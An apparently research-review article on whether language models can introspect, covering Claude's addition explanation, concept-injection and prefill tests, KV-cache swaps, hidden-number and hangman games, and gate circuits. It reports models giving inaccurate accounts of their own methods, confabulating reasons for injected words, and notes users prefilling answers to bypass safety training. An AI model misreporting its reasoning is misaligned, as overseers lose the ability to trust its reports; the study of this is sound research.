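Researchers can tell recall from reconstruction only where the two lead to different answers. They can differ if the model used a method that nobody would guess from the text, if someone changes an earlier hidden state but not the text, or if the model reports a choice that it never wrote down.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered "95". Their attribution graph shows two calculations running in parallel.

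The model adds 36 and 59 with two calculations, one of which is approximate. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other calculation finds only the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

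The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It is also active in text with no explicit sum, such as journal citations, where it helps Haiku predict the year from the volume number. When the researchers replaced it there with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. This is the method schools teach, and its first step resembles the last-digit calculation. But the graph contains no carrying step, because the approximate calculation supplies the tens digit. They also built a graph for "95" in this conversation and found the same features as when the sum was given alone, so the wording of the problem doesn't explain the mismatch between Haiku's explanation and the graph.

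Later positions could almost certainly read the relevant states. In the citation example, the last-digit feature affected the output mainly by activating other features, so it can't have been in the final block. The same is true of the noun features behind "an" and the approximate features that feed the one for sums near 92. The question came only a few words after the answer, so even a short attention window would have covered the distance.

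Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two different learning processes. Training adjusted the addition circuits until they produced correct sums, by whatever method worked. Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying and hardly anyone describes looking for a number near 92 that ends in 5. Neither process rewards a model for learning which words describe the features it used to add the numbers. A later position may be able to read those features even if the model hasn't learned to use them to explain its method.

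This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The graphs trace the number "95", not the words of the explanation, so they can't show whether the explanation drew on any earlier states. Haiku might have read the stored last digit and fitted the rest of the school method around it. The question is also ambiguous, since "how did you get that?" can mean "show that the answer is right". Still, Haiku's account of the tens digit misdescribes what happened and is what anyone would write after looking at the problem, so at least that part of the explanation is a reconstruction.

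### Claude and the word "bread"

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this more directly by changing a model's earlier states and checking whether its answer changed too. In each trial, the prompt asked Claude to read a sentence, such as one about a painting that hangs crookedly, and immediately give the word that came to mind. Lindsey prefilled Claude's answer with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether Claude had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. Claude usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

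Claude can answer this without remembering an intention, because "bread" clearly has little to do with a crooked painting. Lindsey repeated the test with a vector for "bread" added to the hidden states at the sentence, before the inserted word. Lindsey made the vector by recording the state just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 other words. With the vector added, Claude accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. It then found the reason odd and backed away from it, but Lindsey still counted the response as acceptance.

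Lindsey ran the test on 50 random pairs of sentences and words and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply disowned the word. The table shows the main comparisons for Claude Opus 4.1.

| Vector added | Where | How often Claude disowned the word |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | usually |
| The inserted word | the sentence, before the inserted word | significantly less often, at some layers |
| A random other word | the sentence, before the inserted word | more often than with the matching vector |
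| The inserted word | the question about intention | no similar reduction |

The random words show that disturbing the states isn't enough to make Claude accept "bread". Adding the vector at the question shows that Claude doesn't accept the word just because something makes it think of bread while it answers. Lindsey also checked that Claude could still copy out the sentence, so the vector had not overwritten the text.

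The effect peaked slightly more than halfway through the model. Adding the vector about two-thirds of the way through didn't work, although Opus 4.1 was best at detecting injected concepts there. Lindsey infers that the two abilities use different mechanisms. The reading rule may also help explain the difference, because adding the vector at a later layer leaves fewer blocks to carry information about "bread" from the sentence to the question and compare it with the inserted word.

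Among the Claude models tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many of the others showed smaller ones. This comparison uses the best layer and strength for each model, which probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some settings will look good by chance. (The paper's success rate of about 20% is for detecting and naming an injected concept, not for this test.)

### A remembered intention or a better fit

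The text is identical with and without the vector, so the difference in Claude's answers must come from its hidden states. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the word that appeared (the query) with the word that earlier states had predicted (the key). Such a check would be useful in ordinary conversations, because users sometimes prefill a model's answer to get around its safety training.

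However, the vector may also make the sentence seem related to bread. Claude could then judge from the sentence that "bread" is a reasonable response, without reading any record of what it had been about to write. The copying test doesn't rule this out, because Claude could copy the words using early layers and judge their meaning using middle ones. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between recomputing the likely answer from the input and reading a stored intention. Adding the vector only at the position that produces the answer, while leaving the states at the sentence unchanged, would help distinguish them.

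Alternatively, the vector may make "bread" less surprising. When the model processes a token, it can encode how unlikely that token was. At a later position, the model could use this signal to decide whether the word was an accident, without reading which word it had predicted instead.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) proposes two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning that a report depends on internal states in a way the input alone can't explain. The second is that the model represents something about its own states, such as "my answer was a guess". The paper applies these conditions to other experiments, but Lindsey's "bread" test appears to meet the first and leave the second open, because a simple comparison between a predicted word and the actual one could produce the same answers.

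The first condition matters more for recall, but the test supports only a limited kind. Although Claude's answer depends on earlier states, those states didn't cause "bread", because Lindsey inserted it. When Claude accepts the word, it is wrong about where the word came from and invents the reason. At most, the model has recalled that something about bread was present before the word appeared.

### Swapping the cached question in Llama

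Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B. They paired open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as a request to describe haggis. They asked the model to answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer.

When the researchers prefilled "Haggis is" after the open prompt, the model usually detected the prefill. Across five topics with reliable detection, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Replacing the cached keys and values at the user's question with those from the specific prompt lowered that probability to below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. In the reverse test, the researchers let the model choose its own topic and then replaced the cached question. This made the model wrongly report a prefill at some point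 during the response for all eight topics tested.

The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer. The text of the answer and the cached states at the answer stayed the same, so the model must have read the cached question while deciding whether the answer was its own. This is stronger evidence about timing than the "bread" test, because in that test the changed states could influence everything that followed.

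Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested the surprise explanation. They split the effect of the swap into the part along the directions that represent surprise and uncertainty, and the remainder. The first part alone didn't change the verdict, while the remainder reproduced the full effect. At least in this model and task, the report doesn't seem to depend on a general signal that a word was unexpected.

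They interpret the result as a comparison between the answer and an intention stored at the question. But the replacement keys and values came from a prompt that names haggis, so they contain information about a different question as well as any plan for answering it. An answer about haggis fits a question about haggis, which gives the model little evidence of a prefill. A better test would swap the cached keys and values of two open prompts that lead the model to different foods without naming them.

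### Thinking of a number without writing it down

Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret, and the model replies that it has chosen one but doesn't reveal it. If the user later asks for the number, it might seem that the model could recover it only from the hidden states.

The earlier hidden states can't contain a random choice, because the model never receives the sampler's draw. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) applies this point to the key-value cache. If two runs have produced the same text so far, one cache can't hold the number 4 while the other holds 9.

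In a demonstration from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), the prompt told a model to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. When asked about the choice later, the model spread its answers across the ten. When the text stated that the secret choice was number 8, the model assigned about 99.9% probability to 8. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out that models can retain a hidden choice, because the first condition never created a hidden choice that differed between runs.

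A reply to the LessWrong post *There is no one there* compares the model's situation to waking up with no memory of yesterday and reading a transcript in which you said you had picked a number. The comparison fits random choices but leaves out those that the text determines. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" in Haiku's couplet depended only on the text and the weights, and they were present before either word appeared. A model could likewise compute 7 every time it receives the same request, store it in a state that later positions can read, and use it there. Kocakir and Ugurdag's claim that an unwritten decision leaves no trace is therefore right for random decisions but too strong for ones that the text determines.

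Models can store other unwritten conclusions in this way. In one example from *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), the text gives a policy and an order with the status "shipped", which together imply that the model should deny a request. Experiments on Qwen3 and Llama models found this conclusion in cached states after the status, at middle to late layers, and showed that the models used it when they later made the decision. But the text fully determines that conclusion, whereas nothing in "think of a number" makes 7 correct.

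A model can represent a word without writing it, so keeping the word out of the output isn't the main obstacle either. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 represented aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, and did so more strongly when told to think about them than when told not to. *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* reports a similar but smaller effect in an open model. In both cases, the prompt named the word, so the model didn't have to choose it.

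### Seventeen models and a number from 1 to 10

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, looked for a stored number by asking about each possibility separately. Every trial used the same request and the same acknowledgement that the model had thought of a number. The researchers then asked whether it was 1, or 2, and so on up to 10, with 200 trials for each. A model that had chosen a number and answered honestly would have "yes" rates that add up to 1:

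P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, which means they almost always answered "no". Huang and colleagues suggest that these models answered "no" because any single guess is probably wrong.

A total near 1 doesn't prove that the model stored a choice, though. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but it answered "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. Since the text before the question was always the same, a model that had stored 7 and answered from it should have accepted 7 every time and rejected the rest. When the researchers reduced the range to 1 to 3, the same model's total rose to 2.18, so it accepted about two of the three numbers on average.

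These results are good evidence that the answers didn't come reliably from one stored number, but weaker evidence that the hidden states contained no preferred number. Huang and colleagues measured only the answers, and a model could represent 7 and still answer "no" because of a general bias.

Their second test is harder to interpret. A model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing the object's size, weight or other properties with those of other objects. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games, and still did so in 72.5% when the researchers told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings. Most of these failures can therefore be explained without a missing memory.

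### Hangman with several endings

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tests for a stored choice without requiring the model to pick the same secret in every game. A model chose a secret word and answered guesses for four turns. The researchers then copied the conversation into several branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, either the revealed one or one of four alternatives that also fitted the clues.

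All the branches start from the same text and states. If those states contain a definite choice and the model uses it, the model should accept the word it revealed and reject the others. Without private notes or saved reasoning, four open models did this in 2% to 12% of games. Some tended to reject every candidate, while others accepted several. When the researchers kept the models' hidden reasoning in the context, the rate rose to between 82% and 98%.

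The reasoning helped because the model could write the word there, where the user couldn't see it but later positions could read it from the first block on. In the ordinary condition, the researchers deleted the reasoning after each turn, so any word the model had written there was lost. The success of the models with saved reasoning therefore shows that they can use private text, but not that they can keep a choice in hidden states alone.

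Baldelli and colleagues also present a proof that a model restricted to the public conversation can't both leave more than one secret word possible and answer consistently with a fixed secret. If two words fit the conversation so far, the model's next answer has the same probabilities whichever word is the secret. This rules out a secret that could differ while the text stayed the same, but not a model that always computes the same word from the opening request. Such a model could answer consistently while the user still had several words to consider.

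### A consistent game doesn't need a secret

Kocakir and Ugurdag tested ChatGPT Voice in November 2026 with a game in which the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. Only 27,216 numbers are possible, so a computer can check after every answer which ones still fit.

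In all five games, ChatGPT said it had chosen a number, then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, only 73685 fit its first six answers, but when the researchers guessed that number, ChatGPT replied that just two digits were in the right place. When the researchers asked for the secret number at the end, ChatGPT named one in four games, and each contradicted most of its answers in that game. In the fifth, it said it had forgotten the number.

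Language models are prone to errors when comparing digits, so one contradiction could come from a scoring mistake. The numbers named at the end make scoring mistakes a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, but five spoken games in Turkish on one account are a small sample.

Consistent answers wouldn't have proved that the model had made a choice earlier. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe a host that never chooses a number but makes sure each answer fits at least one remaining possibility. In simulations, games against this host took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as games against a host with a real secret. The last remaining possibility looks like the host's original choice, although the host arrived at it only through its answers. A model could likewise give a convincing account of an earlier choice by finding one that fits the conversation. The branching test is better at detecting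 this, because a choice made in one branch after the split isn't available to the others.

### When the reasoning behind an answer is gone

Suppose a model writes in its hidden reasoning that it should recommend a mango because the user dislikes pears, and its visible answer says only "mango". If the system removes the reasoning before the next turn, the model must process the visible answer again without it. The states at "mango" and at the position before it may then differ from those in the original run. When the user asks why, the model can't recall the original reasoning, however well it reads earlier states.

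Kocakir and Ugurdag report that systems differ in whether they keep reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's documentation describes conversations in which reasoning is discarded after each turn, while newer interfaces can preserve it and newer Claude models keep it by default. A researcher testing recall needs to know which applies, because the same visible conversation can produce different hidden states.

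Researchers could adapt the "green" test proposed for Haiku's couplet to an unspoken number. They would search the cached states for a preferred number, replace it with another, and ask the model which number it had chosen. Repeating the test in several branches would show whether the model consistently used a stored choice.

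## Detecting a concept placed in earlier hidden states

A model's reports about its earlier hidden states are hard to check because nobody knows in full what those states contain. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a vector for a known concept, such as "bread", to the states without changing the text. They then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Lindsey introduced this test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, but kept adding the vector while Claude answered, so a correct answer didn't have to draw on earlier states.

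### A vector that exists only in the cache

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, closed this gap. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 blocks, and a conversation with two turns:

1. The first turn tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it, and ends with a short reply fixed in advance. While the model processes this turn, the researchers add a concept vector to its states at every layer from 21 to 42.
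2. They remove the vector but keep the cached keys and values.
3. They add a second message, which asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message, and start the answer with "The answer is".
4. They measure the probability of "yes" as the next token.

The comparison run omits the vector but uses the same text and weights. In both runs, the model processes the question without a vector, so only the cached keys and values from the first turn differ, and any difference in the answer must come from attention to them. The model also writes nothing while the vector is on, so it can't notice itself straying onto the subject of bread. By the reading rule, later positions can read the altered states from about block 22 on, which leaves roughly 40 blocks to use them.

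In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) confirmed in a related experiment on the open model OLMo 3 32B that the effect reaches later positions through attention. They added a vector to one sentence in a list, which disturbed later positions. When they stopped those positions from attending to the sentence, the disturbance there disappeared completely.

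### From 0.3% to 39.9%

Qwen's answers depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. In some runs, the first turn included a document saying that models can read their earlier states through the key-value cache, followed by the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

| Prompt | Probability of "yes" without a vector | With a vector |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Document on introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% |

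The rise in detection from 0.3% to 39.9% is therefore a difference between two prompts, both tested with a vector in the cache. False positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The figures are averages over nine concepts.

The design shows that the answer depends on cached states, but a vector could also push the model towards "yes" on any subject, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested other questions. The vector moved the answers to plain factual questions, which started near zero like the introspection question, by less than 0.2 points. Questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and with some documents they moved more than the introspection question did. Random vectors of the same length raised "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. So an arbitrary disturbance doesn't produce the effect,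 though part of it may come from a general effect on uncertain answers.

The researchers tried 24 prompts and scored each by averaging the rate of correct "yes" answers with the rate of correct "no" answers. Guessing would give 50%. A prompt that accurately described the injection scored 50% without a document and 70% with the document on introspection. A prompt that falsely said the researchers had retrained the model's weights scored 84% with the same document. The model evidently can't tell what kind of change the researchers made.

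A vague question about whether some concept "seems particularly salient" also reached 84% when the document was meaningless filler text. But a model could answer that question correctly just because the vector had made a concept prominent, without detecting that anyone had put it there.

The document doesn't help every model. Adding it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, mainly because the model then answered "yes" in 97% of the runs without a vector. Qwen2.5-72B reached 89% with the document, but other documents worked about as well.

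### Which of nine concepts

To find out whether the cached states also reveal the concept, the researchers gave Qwen a numbered list of the nine concepts in shuffled order and asked which one they had injected. They used the logit lens to read each digit's probability after layer 62. Because the answer is a digit from a shuffled list, a tendency to say "love" after an injection of "love" wouldn't produce the correct digit.

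Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts without error takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. With the accurate description, the mutual information between the injected and predicted concepts was 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the document on introspection. The second figure is about a third of the 3.17-bit maximum. This is like narrowing nine equally likely candidates down to about six without the document and about four with it.

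The average hides large differences between concepts, as these examples from the 1.05-bit condition show.

| Concept | Predicted when injected | Predicted on average, whatever the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The seemingly perfect result for "programming" is less informative than it seems, because the model also favoured that concept after many other injections. If each concept is equally likely to be injected, a prediction of "programming" is right only about a quarter of the time. The model predicted "love" much less often, but that prediction is more informative.

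These predictions also come from layer 62 and aren't the model's answers. In a post about the same project, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report that Qwen couldn't name the concept when asked to do so freely. Detection was at chance with the prompt that gave the most information about the concept, 1.66 bits. A cached concept can thus influence the model's later states even when the model can't say that anything is there.

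### A "yes" that fades in the last layers

The logit lens also shows how the answer develops across layers at the last position of the prompt. The vector's effect on "yes" appears around layer 48, well above the injected layers, and is largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" with a vector approaches 100% under the best prompts. This probability drops sharply in the last two or three layers. The information about which concept was injected follows a similar pattern.

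Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar pattern in two far larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the model wrongly denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, then fell in the late layers. A general push towards "yes" is an unlikely explanation, because injection tended to lower the ratio on ordinary questions with the answer "no".

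A strong "yes" at layer 60 is informative because it depends on whether there was an injection. It isn't a finished answer that is then concealed, since later blocks routinely revise a prediction. When the model goes on to write "no", "yes" is an unchosen alternative. It is hard to recover because a later position can read the state after block 62 only at block 63, with two blocks left to use it. The original vector in the first turn is easier for later positions to read.

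Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training from human feedback may have taught models to deny having unusual abilities, that claims to have them may be rare in the original training text, or that the model may answer "no" by default when a question is unfamiliar. They didn't test any of these explanations.

The loss of information about the concept may also have a more general cause. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) finds that the final layers of Claude models shift from abstract concepts to the word the model is about to write. This doesn't explain why "no" overtakes "yes", since both are possible next words.

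### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts, and in most of their experiments they kept adding the vector while the model answered. Among answers coherent enough to judge, Qwen3-235B reported an injection up to 54% of the time, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. The highest rates for Llama were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the runs without a vector, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

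When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Wrong guesses were generally common, concrete and pleasant words with no clear relation to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly but not its content, and that when they name the right concept, it is usually only because the vector makes them more likely to talk about it.

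Three further experiments support this:

- **A hint.** When the researchers replaced the model's "Ok" in the prompt with the injected word, correct naming rose more than detection did.
- **An early stop.** When they switched the vector off at the end of the question, detection in Qwen hardly changed. With injections at layer 50 or above, however, the model mentioned the right concept much less often.
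- **Timing.** Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words on average for injections at layer 35.

The early stop comes closest to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' design, though the vector was still applied during the question. With injections at layers 20 to 40, switching the vector off made no significant difference to naming. This fits the reading rule, because injecting at an earlier layer leaves more blocks in which the answer can use the cached states. So the claim that naming depends on continued steering holds mainly for the later layers.

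The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because neither finds that open models can reliably name an injected concept without help. The list that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use gives the model the candidates, much as the hint does, and they read the choice from an intermediate layer. Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the vector's effects persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

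### Direct access or inference

A model might notice an injection by direct access, reading the disturbance in its own states, or by inference, working out from the effects that something is wrong. For example, injecting the concept "bread" could make an ordinary prompt look improbable to the model. Both ways depend on hidden states, but inference could also lead a steered model to conclude that someone had tampered with another model whose conversation it was reading.

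Lederman and Mahowald used this difference as a test. While steering Qwen, they asked it whether a different model had received an injection. For injections at many layers, Qwen answered "yes" about as often as it did when asked about itself. For injections at some early layers, it answered "yes" much less often about the other model, and in the first version of their paper they took this gap as evidence of direct access.

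They have since lost confidence in that interpretation. The prompt about another model was much longer than the one about Qwen itself, and when they wrote an equally long prompt about Qwen, detection fell to a similar level. With a short prompt about another model, a gap often remained, but it was smaller. Direct access is still possible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish it from inference.

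Steering also makes the model more likely to accept strange claims. At one of the best settings for detection, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about thoughts injected into itself, so this tendency explains only part of the effect.

Singh and colleagues also tried to separate the possibilities by pushing a model towards a concept with text alone. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept and related everything to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified this as an injected thought, and they couldn't tell the two apart even when "textual manipulation" was one of the options. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only that something is unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that such a prompt also changes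 the hidden states, so a model could read them correctly and still be wrong about what changed them.

### A default "no" that injections switch off

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B computes its answer. They followed Lindsey's procedure, so the vector was present at the last position of the prompt and during the answer. They used a trained substitute to split the feed-forward steps into features, as in an attribution graph, and found two groups of features that matter for the answer.

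"Gate" features promote the answer "No". The most influential one, in layer 45 of 62, is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the vector gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract it. "Evidence carriers" are in earlier layers, just after the injection. Hundreds of thousands of them each respond to certain kinds of disturbance, and together they suppress the gates.

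The interventions fit this account. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. Returning the gates to their normal activity during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed values into a run without an injected vector made the model report an injection up to 25% of the time.

Naming the concept seems to rely largely on other parts of the network. When the researchers prefilled "Yes" and had the model name the concept, returning the gates to normal lowered its success only from 58% to 46%. This helps explain how a model can detect a concept without naming it. Many different vectors suppress the same gates, so the gates' activity contains little information about which concept is present. Detection still depends on the concept, succeeding in 97% of trials for "trees" and in none for "monuments".

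The vector was already at the last position of the prompt, so attention didn't have to move the evidence between positions, and removing whole attention steps had little effect on detection. But in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, attention must bring the evidence forward from the first turn, so this circuit can describe at most the later part of detection there.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, tested whether models can tell where a concept was injected. They listed ten tokens, injected a concept's vector at one or none of them, and asked the model for the position. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters gave the correct position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The result covers only concepts that had worked well in earlier trials.

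Two small groups of attention heads at the end of the prompt were responsible for much of the answer. Thirty-two "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it reported. The researchers then set the gate heads' outputs to those from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs to those from an injection at another. The model named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. The router heads attended mostly to the token after the injected one, so the evidence had apparently moved forward one position before they read it.

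### The role of post-training

Macar and colleagues also compared versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from successive stages of training. The base model, trained only to predict text, and the version trained to imitate good answers both often reported injections that hadn't happened. False positives fell to about zero only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Detection at that stage was modest, about ten points above the false positive rate.

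The benefit seems to come from the contrast between good and bad answers, since further training on the good answers alone didn't help. The pattern of gates being active by default and inactive when a concept is injected is also much weaker in Gemma's base model.

However, a model can report where an injection occurred without post-training. Rubin and colleagues asked the base version of OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered. It answered correctly 90% of the time when they injected a strong vector in the first layer. So preference training may mainly teach a model when to answer "no", rather than make it sensitive to changed states.

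Post-training may also teach the model to say "no" too often. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. This supports the idea that post-training weakens reports in the last layers, but nobody has shown that the same features are responsible in Qwen.

### An injected vector and a natural plan

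An injected vector is probably easier to notice than a plan like "rabbit" in Claude's couplet. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added their vector at 22 consecutive layers, and Rubin and colleagues got their best result with a vector four times as long as a typical hidden state. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, strong vectors often made the answers incoherent, which plans don't normally do.

The injected concept is also unrelated to the text, whereas "rabbit" fits a text that mentions a carrot and needs a rhyme. In Gemma, the gates promote "No" unless something unusual suppresses them. A plan for a word that fits the text might never suppress the gates, even if later positions could read the plan.

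A strong vector also leaves an obvious trace. Rubin and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify the altered sentence 37% of the time in a network with untrained weights, against 11% by chance. Finding such a trace is much easier than working out which of many normal features caused a word.

In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the concepts that models located well differed from the others more in how well the changes they caused matched what the gate heads read than in the size of those changes. Concept vectors usually come from states in which a model is about to discuss the concept. Gurnee and colleagues find that models can report a small set of natural representations but can't report a much larger amount of other processing. The features for "rabbit" might belong to that set, but a feature for adding two numbers of roughly the right size seems less likely to.

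Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had little success in a preliminary test with less artificial states. They filled the first turn's cache with states from a version of Qwen retrained in a way that tends to make it behave badly, then had the original model answer questions. The probability of "yes" to questions about injection rose by 0.8 points on average, while answers to debatable questions moved by 11.9 points. The swapped question about haggis had a much larger effect in Llama, but that question named the dish.

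Rhyme vectors can already steer what open models write. So a closer test would find the smallest change that alters the rhyme, then check whether it also alters the model's report of the word it intended.
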